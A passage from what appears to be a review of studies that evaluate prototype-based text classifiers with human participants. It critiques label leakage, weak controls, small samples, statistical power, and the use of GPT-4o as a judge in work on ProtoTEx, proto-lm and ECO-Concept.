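This could happen only on reviews that the model misclassified. At 97% accuracy, about 4.5 of every 150 judgements would concern such a review, and the lead over LIME was four, so the different wording could account for all of it. The wording could also account for the lead over LIME on QNLI, which was only two or three judgements, because the model makes more mistakes there, about eight in 150 judgements.

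A fair comparison would have asked everyone the same question and had all the methods explain the same model. The paper doesn't make clear whether the highlighting methods explained proto-lm or an ordinary classifier.

### Predicting a model that is almost always right

Removing the labels would not have been enough to make the test informative, because the model was too accurate and the task too easy. In ProtoTEx's balanced sample, people who simply judged the texts themselves could expect to score 50%. With a model of accuracy $a$, a worker who judges sentiment correctly with probability $q$, whether or not the model does, matches it with probability

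$$qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

With model accuracy $a = 0.97$, a worker needs to classify only about 93% of reviews correctly ($q \approx 0.93$) to match 90% of the model's outputs. Even a somewhat less accurate model would have been easy to predict. Koulogeorge and colleagues, including all three of proto-lm's developers, later retrained it with the same encoder, BART-large, and got 92.4% accuracy on SST-2. Someone who classified every review correctly would have matched that version more often than the workers matched the original.

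Xie and colleagues chose their most accurate models because Das and colleagues had found that the usefulness of explanations depended on accuracy. That choice suits a test in which people try to give the right answer, but it leaves hardly any mistakes to predict in a prediction test. In a random sample of 50 SST-2 reviews, the model would misclassify 1.5 on average, and in about one such sample in five it would misclassify none.

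Poché and colleagues found the same problem in prediction tests that use language models in place of people. On film reviews from IMDb, the language models' predictions matched the true sentiment almost every time, whichever explanations they had seen. Explanations helped most clearly when the classifier had to separate emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend testing disproportionately on the classifier's mistakes.

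### Why random examples led to scores below 50%

Workers who saw random prototypes matched only 42.3% of the model's decisions on film reviews, which is surprising because they could also read the reviews. If they had judged the sentiment themselves and been right 93% of the time, they would have scored about 90%, the same as people who saw the real prototypes.

The most likely explanation is that workers trusted the matched reviews more than their own reading. The paper reproduces a form from the part of the study that measured correct answers. Workers read that the model had made its decision by matching the review with similar ones, but the examples shown were random. The review praises "a superb performance in an admittedly middling film", and most readers would probably call it positive. Three of the five examples are labelled negative and two positive, so anyone who followed the majority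 would answer "negative".

Random examples can make people less accurate because they seem authoritative but are uninformative. proto-lm has equal numbers of positive and negative prototypes, so the majority label among five random prototypes matches the verdict half the time. A person who follows that majority has an expected score of 50%, far below what careful reading would achieve.

This explains a score near 50%, and chance may explain why the score was as low as 42.3%. If all the workers saw the same random examples with each review, the score would depend mostly on how often the majority label happened to match the verdict on those 50 reviews. It would match on 21 or fewer about one time in six. The QNLI score of 48.7% is also close to 50%.

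The low scores suggest how workers answered in the prototype condition too. Suppose that they copied the majority label 80% of the time and clicked at random otherwise. With real prototypes, whose labels nearly always match the verdict, they would score about

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

With random prototypes, both copying and clicking would give 50%. These figures are close to the reported 90.0% and 42.3%, and the calculation doesn't assume that anyone read the review or the matched sentences. Other mixtures of reading and copying could produce the 90%, but the random result is hard to explain unless many workers relied on the labels.

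The difference of almost 48 points between real and random prototypes is weak evidence that the real ones helped people understand the model. As in the first ProtoTEx study, the random examples differed from the real ones in class as well as in similarity. Random prototypes from the predicted class would have been a better control.

Another useful condition would have shown five labels and no sentences. If people could predict proto-lm's output equally well from the labels alone, the sentences would have contributed nothing to the score. Poché and colleagues included a comparable control in their own tests, an "explanation" that only names the predicted class. When they hid the class names behind codes such as "Class_0", this control scored higher than every real explanation of the same type, because the language models could learn from it what the codes meant.

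### The removal test

Xie and colleagues also tested faithfulness without human participants. For each input, they ranked the prototypes by similarity and selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They then removed the influence of the selected prototypes by setting their final-layer weights to zero, and measured how much the score of the predicted class fell. In a second version, they kept only the selected prototypes.

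Let $s$ be the original score, $s_{\text{without}}$ the score without the selected prototypes and $s_{\text{only}}$ the score with only those prototypes. The two measures are

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{s - s_{\text{without}}}{s}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{s - s_{\text{only}}}{s}$$

The first, comprehensiveness, is high when the removed prototypes contributed a lot. The second, sufficiency, is low when the selected prototypes produce most of the score by themselves, so a lower value is better.

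In ProSeNet's pizza review, the negative class scored 1.78, and one prototype supplied 1.45 of it. Removing that prototype lowers the score by 1.45, so its comprehensiveness is 1.45/1.78, or 0.81. Keeping only that prototype lowers the score by 0.33, so its sufficiency is 0.33/1.78, or 0.19.

Xie and colleagues averaged their results over four datasets, including SST-2 and QNLI. As expected, comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes made relatively little difference, while keeping only those caused a large drop. They take these trends as evidence that the prototypes influence the model's decisions and that the explanations are faithful.

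The two measures are less independent than they look. proto-lm's score is a plain sum of contributions from its prototypes, so $s_{\text{without}} + s_{\text{only}} = s$. It follows that

$$\text{Comp} + \text{Suff} = \frac{2s - (s_{\text{without}} + s_{\text{only}})}{s} = 1$$

for any set of prototypes. Once comprehensiveness is known, sufficiency adds no new information. The rise in comprehensiveness is also partly automatic, because removing more prototypes with positive contributions has to lower the score further. The more informative result is the contrast between the most and least similar prototypes, which shows that similarity is a reasonable guide to influence on average.

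Even so, the test does not measure the explanations that people saw. The form showed workers five prototypes, but the smallest selection in the test, 1%, contains ten when there are 1,000 prototypes. The five might account for most of the score or only a small part of it.

The test also doesn't cover the displayed sentences, which play no part in the calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured a gap between every prototype and the training text that represented it, in both proto-lm and ProtoTEx. They concluded that such models' explanations are not faithful, so proto-lm's developers no longer held the view they had taken in 2023.

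Xie and colleagues did not analyse whether the removal test and the human scores were related. They could have calculated the comprehensiveness of the five displayed prototypes for each review and checked whether people predicted the model's verdict better when comprehensiveness was high. But such an analysis would probably have found little, because scores were near 90% and the labels revealed the answer. If the program had instead shown five arbitrary positive reviews with every positive verdict and five arbitrary negative reviews with every negative one, the removal test would have given the same results, because the prototypes and weights would not have changed. Workers who copied the labels would have done at least as well as before.

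## A 2025 comparison in which ProtoTEx was rated poorly but helped people predict it

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ProtoTEx with three other methods that explain a verdict through features that recur across the training texts. People found many of ProtoTEx's prototypes incoherent and gave them low ratings. But people who saw its explanations correctly predicted 95% of its verdicts on beer reviews, compared with 81% without explanations.

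### A language model as judge during training

Sun and colleagues designed the comparison to test their own classifier, ECO-Concept. It learns 20 "concepts", such as excessive sweetness in a beer review. Unlike ProtoTEx, which compares whole texts, it works word by word and can highlight the words that belong to each concept. If $A_{m,l}$ is the strength of the link between concept $m$ and word $l$, the model adds up the links to get the concept's activation $t_m$:

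$$t_m = \sum_l A_{m,l}$$

The activations then enter a weighted sum, as the similarities do in ProSeNet. These calculations alone don't make the concepts meaningful to people, so Sun and colleagues added a second training stage. GPT-4o reads ten texts that strongly activate a concept and describes what the highlighted parts have in common, or answers "No relation found". If GPT-4o finds a meaning, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the description to mark matching words in other texts. Training then reduces the difference between these marks and the classifier's own highlights, with more weight on important concepts. For a concept without a clear meaning, training pushes the highlights towards zero, so the classifier relies on it less.

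Human judges would be too slow and expensive for this job, so GPT-4o took their place. To check this substitution, Sun and colleagues asked 42 people to rate their agreement with GPT-4o's descriptions and 21 people to rate the word markings. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5 on every dataset. But the raters saw GPT-4o's answer before giving their opinion, and it is easy to agree with a plausible description. They also judged only ECO-Concept's concepts, so their ratings don't show whether GPT-4o was right about ProtoTEx's prototypes.

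The researchers used the same prompt to describe the other methods' concepts. By this measure, 85% of ECO-Concept's beer concepts had a clear meaning, compared with 20% of ProtoTEx's prototypes. ECO-Concept, unlike ProtoTEx, had been trained on GPT-4o's judgements. The prompt is also about what the highlighted parts of the texts have in common, which suits ECO-Concept better than a model that compares whole texts.

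### Finding the odd one out

In the first human test, intruder detection, Sun and colleagues showed participants four texts, three of which belonged to the same concept, and asked them to find the one that didn't. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trace the method to a 2009 study in which people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list produced by a topic model.

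Forty-two people, recruited through Prolific and paid $10.50 an hour, took part after passing a screening test. The questions covered every concept of every method, and three people answered each question. All the reported scores are consistent with 60 answers per method and dataset, which would be three for each of 20 concepts.

| Dataset | Task | ProtoTEx | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | restaurant reviews | 50.0% | 76.7% |
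| Beer | beer reviews | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Hotel | hotel reviews | 48.3% | 76.7% |
| IMDb | film reviews | 68.3% | 90.0% |
| AG News | news topics | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Twitter | real or fake news | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| SciCite | purpose of a citation | 35.0% | 70.0% |

Across all seven datasets, participants found the intruder in 57% of the ProtoTEx questions and 81% of the ECO-Concept questions. With 420 answers per method, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two methods, Cockatiel and Concept-Shap, which extract concepts from a conventional classifier after training, scored 73% and 59%. ProtoTEx's worst result was 35% on SciCite, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 47%, so people may have been guessing.

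A low score can mean that a prototype's texts have little in common or that several prototypes represent the same thing. GPT-4o counted only a quarter of ProtoTEx's beer prototypes as distinct. If an intruder came from a near-duplicate prototype, it would fit in with the other three texts. ECO-Concept's highlights could also have made the task easier for its readers, because they direct attention to a few words in a beer review that may discuss colour, smell, foam and taste in one paragraph.

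A high score doesn't guarantee that a prototype represents a subtle concept either. If three reviews are negative and one is positive, the intruder is easy to spot even when the prototype represents only negative reviews in general. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a study of features inside a model of protein structure. A language model found the intruder 34.3% of the time, and a simple rule that only compared which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better, at 36.3%. Sun and colleagues could have checked for this kind of shortcut by measuring how often sentiment alone identified the intruder.

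### Where people and language models disagree

The intruder scores also provide a rough check on GPT-4o's verdicts about ProtoTEx. Suppose that people always find the intruder when GPT-4o considers a prototype meaningful and guess otherwise. On film reviews, GPT-4o found a clear meaning in 25% of ProtoTEx's prototypes, so people should have scored

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.44$$

Participants scored 68%, which suggests that they saw patterns in some of the prototypes that GPT-4o had rejected. On SciCite, however, GPT-4o found a meaning in 45% of the prototypes, which predicts a score of 59%, but people scored only 35%. They may have had trouble with sentences from scientific papers.

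Language models can be better substitutes when they do the same task as people. Paulo and Belrose had a person and several language models look for intruders among texts that activated 56 features inside a small language model. The person's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. In a smaller comparison, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. The person usually found the features easier to recognise than the language model did, which fits the film-review result. The human judges were the researchers themselves, so the agreement may not extend to crowdworkers.

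Predicting a classifier's output is harder to delegate to language models. *ConSim* (2025) uses them as simulated participants, but presents them as a way to run large preliminary experiments, not as a replacement for human studies. Poché and colleagues later found that simulated participants could be insensitive to the quality of an explanation. In one task, a classifier used biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described the "dentist" concept with words about teeth and dentistry, and another with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The simulated participants scored 71.2% on average with both methods. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

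### Ratings of the prototypes

The 42 people from the intruder test also rated every concept from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept received the highest ratings on all four questions in every dataset, and ProtoTEx received the lowest in most datasets.

Participants rated each concept after seeing three example texts and GPT-4o's description. When GPT-4o found no common meaning, the description was presumably "No relation found", the phrase specified in its prompt. This would apply to about 16 of ProtoTEx's 20 beer prototypes, but only 3 of ECO-Concept's concepts. Participants who read that phrase would have had a strong hint about how to rate the concept's clarity. The ratings may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's assessment, and they would be more informative if participants had seen only the texts.

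### Predicting the verdicts

Sun and colleagues recruited 24 people for the forward prediction test and used beer reviews and AG News, the two datasets that people had found hardest without explanations. A beer review counts as positive if its overall score is above 3, and an AG News article is labeled as business, science and technology, sports, or world news. The researchers randomly chose 20 texts from each dataset while ensuring that every method's classifier was right on 80% to 90% of them.

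Participants first classified the texts without help. They then saw one method's explanations, predicted the classifier's output and recorded their confidence.

| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | AG News: correct | AG News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
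| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Each score with explanations is a possible percentage of 60 answers. The baseline scores are not, but they are possible percentages of 240 answers, the total from four groups of 60. Twenty-four people answering 20 questions each would give 480 answers, or 60 for each combination of four methods and two datasets. Each combination therefore probably had three participants, and ProtoTEx's 95% probably represents 57 correct answers out of 60.

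If the answers were independent, the standard error of ProtoTEx's gain on beer reviews would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.950 \times 0.050}{60} + \frac{0.808 \times 0.192}{240}} \approx 0.038$$

The gain was 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 22), which exceeds the sampling error. The gain on AG News was 7.5 points (interval about −4 to +19) and could easily be due to chance.

Even the beer result is less certain than this calculation suggests. Each person gave 20 answers, and if answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would almost triple. The margin of error would grow from about 7 points to about 13, and the gain would barely exceed it. Participants also always saw the explanations second, as in Hase and Bansal's study, so practice may account for part of the gain.

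In this test, ECO-Concept led ProtoTEx by only two answers out of 60 on beer reviews and five on AG News, and neither difference is statistically significant. ECO-Concept's large advantage in intruder detection did not clearly carry over to prediction.

### What the baseline measured

Sun and colleagues describe the baseline as "the accuracy of human judgments without explanations". This could mean how often people agreed with the classifier or how often they gave the true answer. The wording and the use of one baseline for all four classifiers suggest the second meaning. If so, the two scores being compared come from different tasks.

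If people classify 81% of beer reviews correctly and the classifier gets 85% right, the people and the classifier could agree on anywhere from 66% to 96% of the reviews, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. The real benefit of ProtoTEx's explanations could therefore be much larger than 14 points or close to zero. The researchers could find out which by scoring the first-round answers against each classifier's output.

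Regardless of the baseline, participants who saw ProtoTEx's explanations must have anticipated at least half of the classifier's mistakes on beer reviews. They matched its answers 95% of the time, while someone who gave the true answer for every review would have matched 80% to 90% of the time. If the classifier made two mistakes, three people gave six answers about them, and at least three of those answers had to be right for the group to reach 57 out of 60. If it made four, at least nine of twelve had to be right. In the original ProtoTEx study, people predicted only 43% of the classifier's mistakes. On AG News, however, the score of 78.3% is lower than someone would have got by always giving the true answer.

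### How much the explanation gave away

Participants could have anticipated the model's mistakes without understanding them, because they saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, and Sun and colleagues had rescaled these contributions to make them easier for non-experts to follow. With two classes, a reader may only need to see which class has the larger contributions.

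The descriptions can reveal the answer too. In one of the paper's examples, a beer review calls the taste "unbelievably sweet" and ends with "Avoid at all costs". The three main ProtoTEx concepts for this review are "Disappointment with beer", "No relation found" and "Head retention" (how long the foam lasts). Anyone could predict a negative verdict from the first description without reading the review. This is label leakage, although less blatant than in the proto-lm study.

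Participants probably couldn't always read the classifier's prediction off the contributions. If they could, they should have scored close to 100% on both datasets with every method, but they scored only 78% to 87% on AG News. AG News has four topics, which may have made the contributions harder to compare, or the main concepts may not have accounted for enough of the score. Testing a group that saw the contributions without the descriptions would have shown how much of the 95% came from the numbers.

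This also explains how ProtoTEx could have poor prototypes overall and still be easy to predict. The ratings and the intruder test counted all 20 prototypes equally, while the explanation of a verdict shows the ones that influenced it most. A classifier with sixteen incoherent prototypes and four clear ones could get terrible ratings, but if one of the clear ones means "disappointed" and has a large weight, it will often reveal the verdict. Different groups of people gave the ratings and made the predictions, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone disliked an explanation and then used it successfully.

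### Lower confidence and trust

On beer reviews, average confidence was 4.28 with ProtoTEx's explanations and 4.52 without explanations. Sun and colleagues conclude that existing methods often produce confusing explanations, which reduce people's trust. They say that explanations from their own method, ECO-Concept, increase trust, but on beer reviews confidence was also lower with them (4.45) than without explanations. ECO-Concept's explanations raised confidence only on AG News, where Cockatiel's also raised it slightly.

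The drop of 0.24 may reflect who did the rating, since some people habitually choose 5 and others 4. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, the average of three people has a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger than the drop.

Even a reliable drop in confidence would not necessarily mean a drop in trust. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) describes confidence as feeling secure about one's own decision, whereas trust involves being vulnerable to the consequences of someone else's decision. Sun and colleagues' participants rated their confidence in their own answers, and nothing bad happened to them if the classifier was wrong. The question also changed between rounds, and people are naturally surer that a beer review is negative than that a particular program will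 classify it as negative.

Lower confidence could even go with greater reliance on the classifier. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) cites earlier research in which people with little confidence in themselves were more likely to accept an AI's prediction. *Why not both?* (2023) adds that people may rely on a model they don't trust because they lack the knowledge to decide for themselves, or may agree with it by coincidence. A better test would observe behaviour, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) uses this measure and considers it stricter than counting how often people agree with the AI. Sun and colleagues' data can't be used this way, because participants who changed their answers in the second round were following the instruction to predict the classifier.

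Some loss of confidence might also be appropriate, since a careful reader should hesitate when a favourable review comes with an explanation that points to a negative verdict. If confidence fell mainly on reviews the classifier got wrong, the explanations were working as warnings, but if it fell equally on all reviews, participants were more likely confused. The averages can't distinguish these cases. Participants also rated each explanation for understandability, plausibility and helpfulness, and these ratings are more direct evidence of confusion than confidence is.

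Hase and Bansal had already failed to find a reliable link between ratings and correct predictions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a clearer conflict between people's ratings and their performance. In its main experiment, 65 people judged whether photographed meals were high in fat, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its answers with photos of similar meals or a list of ingredients. People trusted it more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredients.

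Buçinca and colleagues also had 183 other people predict the AI's answers. This time, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and they predicted its answers equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%). So the prediction test did not reveal a difference that mattered when people made their own decisions. ProtoTEx's 95% may likewise be a poor guide to whether its explanations would help people judge beer reviews or notice the classifier's mistakes in ordinary use.

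### Differences from the original ProtoTEx

Sun and colleagues retrained ProtoTEx with RoBERTa as the encoder instead of the BART-large used by Das and colleagues. The retrained classifier was about as accurate as ECO-Concept on most of the datasets, so it was a reasonable competitor. The explanations in the original study were five bare training sentences, but in the published beer example, Sun and colleagues replaced the training texts with short descriptions by GPT-4o. If participants saw this form, the 95% result shows that descriptions and contributions can make ProtoTEx predictable, but it doesn't show that the displayed examples can.

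The researchers were also evaluating their own method, ECO-Concept, and several of their choices suited it. These included the prompt and the use of 20 concepts, the number at which ECO-Concept did best on most measures. But they recruited strangers on Prolific, who were less likely to know which method the researchers favoured.

None of the seven datasets involved propaganda. The closest was the Twitter collection of real and fake news, where people found ProtoTEx's intruders 73% of the time, but Sun and colleagues didn't use that dataset for the prediction test. Beer reviews usually say openly whether the writer enjoyed the beer, and a description such as "Disappointment with beer" can capture that. A language model's description of the negative prototype in the propaganda classifier might be less informative.

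## How the studies compare in size, controls and scoring

The headline scores in the prediction tests were 95% for ProtoTEx on beer reviews, 90% for proto-lm on film reviews and 50% for ProtoTEx on propaganda. Ranking the tests by these scores means little, because the classifiers differed in accuracy and the researchers compared the explanations with different alternatives. The table lists the main tests, with "about" marking counts inferred from published figures.

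| Study and model | Task | People or answers | Distinct items | Measure | Compared with | Main result | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, ProSeNet | restaurant reviews | about 12 answers per question | 70 questions | matching | the same model before revision | 61.8%, then 68.2% | no |
| Hong and colleagues, ProtoryNet | restaurant reviews | 111 people | 10 questions per model | matching | ProSeNet | ProtoryNet higher | significance tests |
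| Hong and colleagues, ProtoryNet | Yelp reviews | 111 people, split between models | 3 reviews per model | finding the faulty prototype | ProSeNet | ProtoryNet higher, significant for technical group only | significance tests |
| Hase and Bansal, own prototype model | film reviews | 223 answers | 16 or 32 inputs per test | forward and counterfactual prediction | no explanation (same people, earlier); four rival methods | +3.7 points | 95% intervals |
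| Das and colleagues, ProtoTEx | propaganda | part of 540 answers | 20 sentences | recognising propaganda | no examples; random examples | 59% alone; with examples and verdict, 84% if the model was right, 26% if wrong | no |
| Das and colleagues, ProtoTEx | propaganda | about 60 answers per condition | 20 sentences | forward prediction | random examples | 50% against 43.3% | no |
| Xie and colleagues, proto-lm | film reviews | about 150 or 300 answers per condition | 50 texts | forward prediction | random prototypes; three rival methods | 90.0% against 42.3% (random) and 87.3% (LIME) | no |
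| Sun and colleagues, ProtoTEx | seven datasets | 42 people, about 420 answers per method | about 20 questions per dataset | finding the intruder | three rival methods | 57% against 81% for the best rival | no |
| Sun and colleagues, ProtoTEx | beer reviews | 24 people, about 60 answers per method | 20 reviews | forward prediction | no explanation (same people, earlier); three rival methods | 95.0% against 80.8% without explanations | no |

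### Many answers about few texts

The usual formulas for the margin of error assume that answers are independent, meaning that one answer does not help predict another. Answers from the same person or about the same text are not independent, because a careful reader tends to be right on many texts and nearly everyone is right about an obvious sentence.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent answers the data are worth. Suppose that $n$ answers fall into groups of $m$, such as all the answers about one review, and that any two answers in a group have a correlation of $\rho$. Their effective number is

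$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If all 111 people in the ProtoryNet survey answered all ten matching questions about a model, they gave 1,110 answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, these provide as much evidence about reviews in general as 1,110/23, or about 48, independent answers. A thousand more participants would hardly increase that number, because it cannot exceed 10/0.2, or 50, with ten questions, but ten more reviews would double the limit.

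The correlation between workers' answers about the same review was probably higher in the proto-lm study, where all the workers who judged a review presumably saw the same five labels. If it was 0.5, 150 answers, three about each of 50 reviews, give only as much information as 75 independent answers.

Comparisons between two conditions are more reliable when both use the same texts, because a hard sentence then lowers both scores. But the examples may still help with some sentences and mislead on others, and only using more sentences can average out that variation.

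### How many answers ProtoTEx needed

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To detect a true rise from 43.3% to 50%, the two scores in the ProtoTEx prediction study, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left(0.433 \times 0.567 + 0.50 \times 0.50\right)}{(0.50-0.433)^2} \approx 870$$

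independent answers. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power.

With about 60 answers per condition, the study had roughly an 11% chance of detecting such a difference. Using all 540 answers from both ProtoTEx studies for this comparison would have raised the chance to about 35%. Sixty answers per condition are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

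A study needs more answers when each person gives several, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. If each person judges 20 sentences and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, each condition needs 2.9 times as many answers as it would if all answers were independent, or about 2,500 from 126 people. With ten sentences each, it would need 1,650 answers from 165 people. Studies of this size are affordable. At the 20 cents per task that Xie and colleagues paid, 5,000 judgements, or about 2,500 in each of two conditions, would cost $1,000 before platform fees.

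Adding participants would not make up for having only 20 sentences. If the benefit of ProtoTEx's examples varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 20 sentences would have a standard error of 5.6 points even with unlimited participants, almost as large as the 6.7-point difference. Under the same assumption, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 110 sentences.

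Das and colleagues considered 70 responses sufficient, a figure they took from Agnieszka Bojko's *Eye Tracking the User Experience* (2013). They describe it as the number needed for between-subject studies, in which each person sees only one condition, but don't state the effect size it refers to or whether it is a number of people or of answers.

The phrase "between-subject" suggests that the 70 are people. With 35 people in each of two groups, a study has 80% power to detect a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation in a measure such as viewing time, which is a fairly large effect. Answers scored as right or wrong have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so ProtoTEx's 6.7-point difference is only 0.13 standard deviations, a fifth as large. Detecting an effect that small with the same power takes about 25 times as many people, or 875 per group. So 70 people may be reasonable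 for some eye-tracking studies, but that can't justify the size of this one.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) examined 284 recent conference papers in which people judged machine-generated text. None had used a power analysis to choose its sample size, only 9% reported statistical metrics, and 23% left out the number of annotators. Among the papers that gave that number, three was the most common. These papers are about text generation, so they are not evidence about the quality of the prototype studies. But proto-lm using three workers and ProtoTEx not reporting its number of participants were evidently not unusual for the field.

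### What each control rules out

A condition without explanations shows whether explanations help at all. Hase and Bansal, and also Sun and colleagues, tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. This removes differences between people but not the effect of practice. Randomly assigning people to one condition or the other would control for practice but require more participants.

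If people do better with the model's own examples than with random ones, the benefit can't come merely from seeing five sentences of the right kind or from spending longer on the question. Das and colleagues justify using random examples as a control by citing research on sentence similarity, where random sampling gives a reasonable lower bound. This justification holds only if random examples are merely uninformative, but in their propaganda study people did worse with random examples than with none.

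The likely reason is that random examples have mixed labels. In a model with equal numbers of positive and negative prototypes, five random prototypes all match the predicted label only once in 32 times, while the five nearest almost always do. ProtoTEx always displays at least four examples from propaganda prototypes, but only about 6% of random sets of five would contain four or more propaganda sentences. A difference in scores could therefore come from the examples' labels or from their resemblance to the input.

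Comparing an explanation method with rival methods helps a designer choose between them. It also helps rule out the possibility that any explanation would have raised scores equally, for instance by making people concentrate. But a method can beat its rivals without being better than no explanation at all.

### Unrelated examples with the same labels

None of the studies in the table used a control that would separate the effect of the examples' labels from the effect of their resemblance to the input. This control requires only a small change to the random-example condition. For each input, the program replaces each of the five examples the model would display with a randomly chosen training text that has the same label. If proto-lm would show five positive reviews, participants in the control group see five other positive reviews.

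The replacement labels match the model's prediction even when it is wrong, so a participant who copies the majority label gets the same score in both groups. If the real examples reliably lead to higher scores, the reason must be something else about the sentences, most plausibly their resemblance to the input.

In the proto-lm study, people scored 48 points higher on film reviews with real prototypes than with random ones. Testing people with unrelated reviews that carry the same labels as the real prototypes would show how much of that gap comes from the labels and how much from the choice of sentences. If people scored 88% in that test, the labels would account for about 46 points and the choice of sentences for two. If they scored 60%, the choice of sentences would account for 30. The published results are compatible with both outcomes.

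This control would still be necessary if the printed labels were hidden, because readers can tell that "utterly absorbing" is praise. Hiding the labels would prevent only the crudest form of label leakage.

Texts near a prototype may be unusually clear examples of their class. To allow for this, the program could take the replacements from the examples displayed for the model's other prototypes in the same class. proto-lm has hundreds to choose from. ProtoTEx has at least 14 unused propaganda prototypes for any input, but only one prototype for harmless sentences, so the harmless replacement would have to be another sentence near that prototype.

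The effect of resemblance alone may be small, so the test would need many participants. Detecting a rise from 85% to 90% takes about 680 independent answers per condition.

### The same score on easy and hard tasks

On an easy task with an accurate classifier, people can score well without using the explanation. The next table compares each result with the score of someone who always gives the true label or, for Hase and Bansal's counterfactual questions, someone who always repeats the model's original prediction.

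| Prediction test | Score with prototypes | Score when ignoring them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm, film reviews | 90.0% | 97% | −7 |
| proto-lm, questions and answers | 92.0% | 95% | −3 |
| ProtoTEx, beer reviews | 95.0% | 80% to 90% | +5 to +15 |
| ProtoTEx, news topics | 78.3% | 80% to 90% | −12 to −2 |
| ProtoTEx, propaganda | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | about 66% | 50% | +16 |

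By this measure, Hase and Bansal's 66% is more impressive than proto-lm's 90%, but it isn't evidence that prototypes helped, because participants had already reached about 63% without them. The benchmark also assumes that people have perfect knowledge, which is nearly realistic for film reviews but not for propaganda, where the balanced sample makes their knowledge irrelevant anyway.

When people do the classifier's own task, its difficulty affects how much an explanation can help them. Someone who already judges 93% of film reviews correctly can improve by at most seven percentage points. People judged only 59% of the propaganda sentences correctly, which leaves far more room for improvement. But people who can't recognise propaganda will also find it hard to notice when the examples support a wrong verdict from the classifier, so a study on a hard task needs to report results for correct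 and incorrect verdicts separately, as Das and colleagues did.

### Human evidence for newer models

Sun and colleagues tested ProtoTEx on people again in 2025, but other recent work on text prototypes has relied on automatic scores and worked examples.

Like ProtoryNet, *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) addresses reviews that mix praise with complaints. For each prototype, the model finds the best-matching passage in the review and displays the two together. This could show readers which part of the input mattered, which they have to guess when prototypes are whole texts. Wei and Zhu call the explanations "intuitive and user-friendly" but did not test them on people.

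Wei and Zhu tested accuracy on seven datasets, where ProtoLens beat both ProSeNet and ProtoryNet. When they removed the step that pulls prototypes towards real training sentences, accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. This shows that the step helps classification. Wei and Zhu take it as evidence that the step makes the model more interpretable, which the result does not show. In another of their experiments, a hotel-review classifier was 96.3% accurate with its own prototypes and 95.4% accurate with prototypes from Yelp, which suggests that accuracy and interpretability are only loosely connected.

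Some of the published examples would suit a user study. In one negative film review, ProtoLens matches "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype that Wei and Zhu describe as frustration with the film. Out of context, the phrase could just as well be praise. Their examples for Amazon product reviews include "I enjoyed this place and will go back", which sounds like a restaurant review.

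In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) explain a large language model's verdicts with ProtoSurE, a system that trains a small, separate prototype classifier to imitate the model and presents the classifier's prototypes as the explanation. The classifier gave the same verdict as the language model about 90% of the time. Wei and colleagues evaluated ProtoSurE with seven automatic measures and a case study, and report no experiment with people. Several of the automatic scores kept improving as they raised the number of prototypes, to as many as 4,000. It is not known whether people find such a large set easier or harder to understand.

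An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Explain*, claims that sentence-level prototypes "enhance human comprehension significantly" compared with methods that score individual words. Its evidence also consists of automatic measures and examples, and the examples may be only schematic. In the earlier version, a sentence about a breakfast of "a few cold pastries" and excellent coffee has a similarity of 0.75 to the breakfast prototype. In the 2026 case study, a sentence about a breakfast that "exceeded expectations" has the same similarity, and two sentences about helpful staff both score 0.88. If the examples are schematic, they explain how the method is meant to work but are not evidence of what a reader would learn from real output.

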